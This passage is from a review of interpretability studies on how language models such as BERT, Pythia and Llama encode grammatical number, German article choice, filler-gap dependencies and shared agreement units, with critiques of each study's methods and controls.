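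The researcher would fit the direction on some grammatical phenomena and test it on others, so that it couldn't succeed by responding to particular words. GPT-2 small would be a natural first model because both studies used it. To affect the words after the error, the researcher would have to make the edit well before the last layer, at the word where the sentence goes wrong rather than at the final full stop.

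The measurement should also start after the wrong word, because in "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" a detector can affect only "Kayla" and the full stop. Hardy and Padó added up the changes over the whole sentence, which includes effects on the wrong word itself that can't come from detecting the error. The choice could matter, because Warstadt and colleagues found that GPT-2 and an older model, Transformer-XL, sometimes scored quite differently depending on whether the comparison included the later words. Many BLiMP sentences end soon after the error, so the experiment would need longer ones.

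The prediction should allow for effects in either direction. F1 assumes that a detector lowers the probability of what follows an error. But models are trained to predict text well, including text with mistakes, so a detector might help the model predict the rest of a faulty sentence, for instance by raising the probability of further mistakes. Removing the detector would then make the rest of the sentence less probable, and the feature would fail F1 despite being a real detector.

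If removing the direction changed the model's predictions after errors but kept those on grammatical sentences within a small margin of the random control, and both results held for phenomena not used to find the direction, the model would have a detector spread over many SAE features. If predictions changed equally for both kinds of sentence, the direction would have the same problem as Hardy and Padó's candidates. If predictions didn't change, even though new probes could no longer decode grammaticality from that layer or any later one, Li and Kim's direction would carry information that the model computes but doesn't use to predict the next words.

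## Tests of number agreement and other specific grammatical features

A language model can hardly choose reliably between "is" and "are" without some information about whether the subject is plural, whereas it can prefer correct sentences without detecting incorrect ones. Claims about grammatical number therefore have more initial support than the claim that Hardy and Padó tested. The number information must be available at the last word before the verb, and researchers know which verb form to expect if they change that information. It is less clear whether they can isolate a feature that carries it, and whether that feature has the same function in every kind of sentence.

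### Two number neurons in BERT

An early attempt used individual neurons. According to the "knowledge neuron" thesis, a model stores each fact in a handful of neurons in its MLP layers, so editing those neurons should edit the fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. They gave BERT sentences from BLiMP such as "Carl cures those/\*that horses" with the determiner masked, and scored each neuron by

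$$\alpha = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\gamma$$

where $\bar w$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P$ is the probability of the right word. The integral raises the neuron from zero to its normal level and adds up the effect on the probability. For a single neuron it equals $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, which is the probability that the word loses when the neuron is switched off.

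One neuron scored highly for every determiner-noun pair with "these" or "those". Another scored highly for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that". Switching off the first, plural neuron made "these" and "those" less probable, as expected, since it had been chosen for that effect. It also made "several", "both" and "multiple" less probable and most singular words more probable. These changes are more informative because the search had not used any of these words.

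But switching off the neurons rarely changed BERT's choice. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% on these sentences, and by less on three related datasets. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which doesn't require a plural noun ("scattered rioting" is fine) but usually occurs with one. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons hold patterns of word use, not knowledge of grammar.

The small drop in accuracy is good evidence that the choice doesn't depend on these neurons alone. The result for "scattered" seems to me weaker evidence than they suggest. BERT learned by predicting words, so if it represents "horses" as plural, it should use that to predict both "those" and "scattered", and removing the information should make both words less probable. The result counts against a neuron dedicated to the agreement rule, but we would expect it from a neuron that carries the noun's number.

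They also tried ROME, a method that rewrites some of a model's weights to change one association. After they edited GPT-2 XL to continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is", it also gave "is" for "The authors near the dancers", but still gave "are" for the pilots. But an edit aimed at one subject need not affect others, so this result is better evidence about ROME than about how GPT-2 XL handles agreement.

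Niu and colleagues called for studies of the whole circuit behind a decision, including the attention layers that carry information between words. Later work on agreement has moved toward such studies.

### Following number from the noun to the verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov traced grammatical number through a small model, Pythia-70M, in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the output of each attention and MLP layer and the vectors that represent words at the model's input and output. They used Cliff's delta to select features that separated singular from plural sentences, then tested whether changing those features changed the verb.

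The score $B$ measures how strongly the model prefers singular verbs to plural ones. It compares the singular and plural forms of 367 verbs, because a feature that favours the perfect tense could also affect a single pair such as "has" and "have". The score adds up the logarithms of the ratios between the two forms' probabilities, giving more weight to verbs that are likely in the context.

They then gave a feature in a plural sentence, such as "The dogs in the park", the value it had in the matching singular sentence. The effect is the share of the gap between the two sentences that this closes:

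$$\text{strength of removal} = \frac{B_{p \to s} - B_p}{B_s - B_p}$$

If the plural sentence scores −1, the singular one 2 and the edited plural one 0.5, the strength is 1.5/3, or 0.5. The strength of adding a plural feature to a singular sentence works the same way in reverse. The table shows the strongest input feature in each model, with the strength of removal followed by the strength of addition:

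| Model | "The men in the park" | "The men that the dog sees" | "The man that the dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

These are substantial effects for single features, and within each model the same feature had the strongest effect in all three kinds of sentence. But a strength of 0.5 only moves the model's preference to the midpoint between the two sentences, so the model may still prefer the same verb form. In Pythia, adding the strongest plural feature closes about a fifth to a quarter of the gap.

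Pythia also had seven or eight such input features for each kind of sentence, and each responded most strongly to different nouns. One was strongest on groups of people ("men", "children", "voters"), one on objects ("lamps", "buckets") and one on art, learning and religion ("poems", "saints"). The first, at least, isn't a detector of final "s", since "men" and "children" don't end in one. For sentences like "The men that the dog sees", the effects of removing each feature add up to 3.6, although the whole gap is 1. The features therefore can't contribute separately to the verb. Their directions probably overlap, so that editing one partly edits the others. Solinsky and Pakhomov also suspect that their SAEs split features that belong together.

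To trace the information through later layers, they set a plural-noun feature at "dogs" to the value it has when the noun is singular. On average, this moved a plural-verb feature in the last layer, at the final word before the verb, 75% of the way to its own singular value. The most important effect at the output was indirect, because plural nouns suppress a feature there that favours singular verbs by default.

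Pythia also has a longer route, through the word right after the subject. This route feeds a plural-verb feature that appears on every word of a following relative clause. The feature helps with a distant verb but interferes with a nearer one. After "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should be singular, but the feature from "lawyers" is still active. Removing the feature at the last word took away much of the interference. This is close to Harding's proposed repair test, in which correcting a wrong value should correct the output. Few studies of grammar have tried that test.

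### Features that track number without controlling the verb

Other results from Pythia show that neither a feature's activity nor its effect is enough on its own. For example, some features that are active on plural nouns have no influence on the verb, so a search based on activity alone would have returned too many features.

The opposite case, in which a feature can change the verb but the model doesn't normally use it for agreement, is easier to miss. One feature in the fifth layer strongly promoted plural verbs whenever Solinsky and Pakhomov set it at the last word of "The man that the dog sees". Without edits, however, it followed the number of "dog", not that of "man", so the model wasn't using it to make the later verb agree with "man". Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that a candidate feature must also take clearly different values in the right and wrong contexts when the model runs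 unedited.

A control with random directions was just as useful. The researchers looked for features in the part of an attention head that determines which earlier word to attend to, and removed 1,024 of them one at a time. For about 11.0% of these features, removal weakened the link between the plural noun and the plural verb by more than half. Without the control, these would have counted as over a hundred discoveries, but removing random directions had the same effect 11.6% of the time, and the researchers abandoned this part of the search.

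### Whether the models mark only the plural

Nearly all the number features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found were more active on plurals. Among the input features of the two larger models, they found only one that was more active on singulars, in Llama. They take this pattern to mean that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, which linguists call a *privative* contrast. They point out that many human languages also treat the plural as the marked form.

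The SAE could produce this pattern by itself, because its training favors using few active features. Suppose a model represents singular and plural as equal and opposite values along one direction. If singulars are more common, the SAE can use fewer active features by putting the singular value into its constant term and using a feature only for plurals. The result would look privative even though the model represents both numbers symmetrically. Training an SAE on text in which plurals outnumber singulars would help show whether the pattern comes from the model or the SAE.

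The difference between removing and adding features is even weaker evidence. If a model used a single feature to mark only the plural, adding that feature should work about as well as removing it. Pythia's pattern, in which removal worked better, would also arise if a later layer required several plural features at once, because removing any one of them would disrupt the plural but adding one would not be enough to produce it. In Llama, adding the main feature worked better than removing it, although Llama's features were also nearly all plural.

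### How far the number claim has been tested

There is good evidence that grammatical number can be decoded, and the evidence that Pythia uses it is better than in most studies because it combines edits in both directions, a check on normal behaviour and a traced path to the verb. The replication in Gemma and Llama covers only the input features. Editing those features is close to replacing "dogs" with "dog", so an effect on the verb is less surprising than it would be after an edit in a middle layer.

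The test of selectivity was only partial. The score $B$ penalises crude damage by falling if an edit makes verbs in general more or less likely. But it doesn't show whether the edit also changed the noun's meaning or the verb's tense, and because it combines the penalty with the effect on agreement, a large effect can offset some damage. The number features also weren't compared with random directions, as in the test that revealed a problem with the attention features.

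The main features worked across three kinds of sentence, but some of the verb features did not. The plural-verb feature on the longer route matters only when other words separate the subject from the verb. Nobody has tested whether the same features control "themselves" or "these". The features may extend beyond English, since the output feature that favours "are" and "have" also favours the French, Portuguese and Italian plural verbs "sont", "são" and "hanno".

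### Rules and word pairings in German articles

Number in English has two values, and most nouns show theirs. The German word for "the" is a harder case because it depends on both the gender of the noun and its case, and the same form appears in unrelated places:

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
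| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, used this overlap to test whether models apply a rule or rely on memorised associations. If a model represents gender and case, it should be possible to change "der" to "die" for masculine nominatives without changing "der" for feminine datives. If it has memorised which words go together, changing one use of "der" may also change the others.

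Drechsel and colleagues' method, GRADIEND, changes the model's weights instead of its activations. For a sentence with a masked article, it computes how the weights would need to change to make a different article more likely. A small network compresses many such changes into a single number and expands that number into one update for the whole model. During training, sentences from all the other combinations of gender and case serve as examples where nothing should change. They then applied each update as strongly as they could while keeping at least 99% of the model's general language score.

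The updates spilled over to nouns outside the targeted combination of gender and case. In GermanBERT, an update meant to replace "der" with "die" for feminine genitives raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points there, but also by 1.40 points for feminine datives and 0.66 for masculine nominatives. An update from "der" to "des" for feminine genitives was much more selective. It raised the probability of "des" by 3.70 points for feminine genitives, but by only 0.25 for feminine datives and 0.08 for masculine nominatives. Across six models, the updates produced both spillover and changes that followed gender or case. The largest model, a Llama with 3.2 billion parameters, showed less spillover.

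They also compared the 1,000 weights that each update changed most. For updates that swapped the same two articles in different grammatical settings, the highest overlap between any two updates averaged 75% to 90%, depending on the articles. In a control group whose settings all used different articles, the highest overlap averaged 38.9%.

Drechsel and colleagues conclude that a purely rule-based account is unlikely to be sufficient, and that models memorise at least to some extent. The overlap in weights only weakly supports this, because even a model that worked out gender and case perfectly would still have to turn the result into "der" or "die", and all updates for that pair could act on this last step. The spillover is also weak support. It shows that the edits were not selective, but this may be because the model has no separate variables for gender and case, or because GRADIEND did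 not find them.

The effects were also small, typically under one percentage point, and a manual check found that only 82% of the automatic labels for gender and case were correct. A more direct test would use invented nouns whose gender is revealed in an earlier sentence. If the model then picks the right article in a case it hasn't seen with that noun, memorised article-noun pairings can't explain its success.

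### Carrying a direction from one construction to another

Transfer is a good test of generality because researchers find a direction using one set of sentences and test it on another. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) applied this test to seven constructions in which a phrase comes before the empty position it belongs to. They include questions ("I know who the man liked"), clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked") and topicalisation ("Actually, the boy, the man liked").

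In one study, researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn a direction from one construction, or from all but one. Given the pair "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked", copying the value along this direction from the first sentence into the second should make the model expect a full stop instead of "him". They then made the same kind of swap in a construction left out of training. DAS can create a route to the output that the model doesn't normally use, but nothing in the training would push that route to work in other constructions too.

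One control was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but leaves no gap. The other contrasted verbs that need an object with verbs that don't, as in "some man liked" and "some man ran", so the model again had to choose between "him" and a full stop. A direction that merely made full stops more likely would have transferred to this control. In the single-clause sentences, transfer between filler-gap constructions was significantly stronger than transfer to either control at every position. The main results come from Pythia-1.4B, and two larger Pythia models behaved similarly.

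Transfer was far from uniform, however. It was weaker when one sentence was about a person and the other about a thing, even when both used the same construction, although the grammatical rules here are the same for "who" and "what". Directions learned from other constructions had less effect on embedded questions and relative clauses than on the rest. Directions from single-clause sentences worked on the opening words of two-clause sentences, lost much of their effect at the first verb and recovered towards the second verb.

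Directions found in common constructions tended to transfer to other constructions, and rare constructions tended to benefit from this transfer. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that models learn robust mechanisms for common constructions and reuse them for similar rare ones. Topicalisation is an exception, since it is rare but received little transfer. (*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) cites it as an example of a construction that receives transfer, which doesn't match the original result.) Relative clauses are another exception, since they are the most common of the seven constructions but their directions transferred little to the others. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to a lack of similarity to the other constructions. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

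Some of the transfer may depend on shared words. Several of the constructions use "who" or "what", and weaker transfer between people and things would be expected if the direction partly tracks those words. Clefts are more convincing evidence of a shared mechanism, because the phrase at the front is an ordinary noun phrase.

Partial transfer is also hard to interpret, because it can occur even when two constructions share a feature completely. Suppose both use a direction $u$, but DAS learns $a = 0.8u + 0.6v$ from the first, where $v$ is perpendicular to $u$ and matters only there. In the second construction, two sentences differ by $\delta$ along $u$ and not at all along $v$. The swap then adds

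$$(\delta u \cdot a)\,a = 0.8\,\delta\,a = 0.64\,\delta u + 0.48\,\delta v$$

so it changes the shared feature by only 64% of the intended amount. A transfer rate of 64% could therefore come from one shared feature and an imperfect direction, or from two features that only partly coincide. Learning a single direction from both constructions, and testing it on new sentences from each, would help to tell these apart.

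### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

If different grammatical rules share a mechanism, they should also rely on the same units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues, whose ablations lowered accuracy on BLiMP more than random ablations did, tested this by comparing the top 1% of units they had selected for each of BLiMP's 67 datasets.

The selection was stable, with two halves of the same dataset sharing between 63% and 95% of their selected units, compared with about 1% when the researchers assigned the labels arbitrarily to grammatical sentences. Datasets on determiner-noun agreement shared 69% of their units with one another on average, those on subject-verb agreement 40%, and those on words like "themselves" 23%. The overlap between these three kinds of agreement was 15% to 23%, compared with only 6% to 8% between agreement and other phenomena. Datasets on quantifiers shared few units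 with one another, although linguists group them together.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for the models. The 13% overlap between agreement units and units that respond to swapped nouns or verbs makes this less certain, because it is nearly as large as the overlap between different kinds of agreement and larger than the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar. Some of the shared units may respond to changes in nouns and verbs rather than to agreement. A closer control would change a word's ending without breaking a grammatical rule, as in "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusted Kayla".

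In Gemma, agreement units for English and Russian overlapped by 10%, and those for English and Chinese by 2%. Across 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement. These results are consistent with a common mechanism, but overlap alone doesn't show that the model uses the shared units for agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues removed each phenomenon's units and tested the model on that same phenomenon. An experiment is still needed to test whether removing the units found with "that chair" makes the model get "The author is" wrong without changing its performance on islands or quantifiers.

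*LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE features to study a wider range of linguistic phenomena. It compares sentences that differ in the phenomenon under test to see what a feature responds to, and intervenes on the feature to see what it changes. Drechsel and colleagues cite this work as a sign that grammatical concepts can match reusable directions inside a model. Whether a given feature is also selective depends on what else changes when researchers edit it, as the German articles illustrate.

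None of these studies required every criterion to hold jointly, as Hardy and Padó did, so their more positive results partly reflect an easier test:

| Phenomenon | Claim | Criteria tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement (Niu and colleagues) | Two neurons in BERT store number | Use, effects on other words | The effect extends to new plural words, but accuracy falls by at most 5.2 points |
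| Subject-verb agreement (Solinsky and Pakhomov) | Plural features on the noun control the verb | Decodability, use, generality across sentence types, selectivity in part | Strong support for use in Pythia; only input features tested in Gemma and Llama |
| German articles (Drechsel and colleagues) | Models choose articles purely by rule | Selectivity across gender and case, overlap in weights | Edits spill over, but this may be a fault of the method |
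| Filler-gap dependencies (Boguraev and colleagues) | Different constructions share a mechanism | Use, transfer, two control tasks | Transfer exceeds both controls but varies with the construction and the words |
| Several kinds of agreement (Kryvosheieva and colleagues) | They rely on shared units | Consistency, use within each phenomenon, overlap | Units overlap, but nobody has tested the effect of the shared ones |
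| Many linguistic phenomena (Jing and colleagues) | SAE features match linguistic concepts | Response to contrasting sentences, use | Drechsel and colleagues read the results as support for reusable features |
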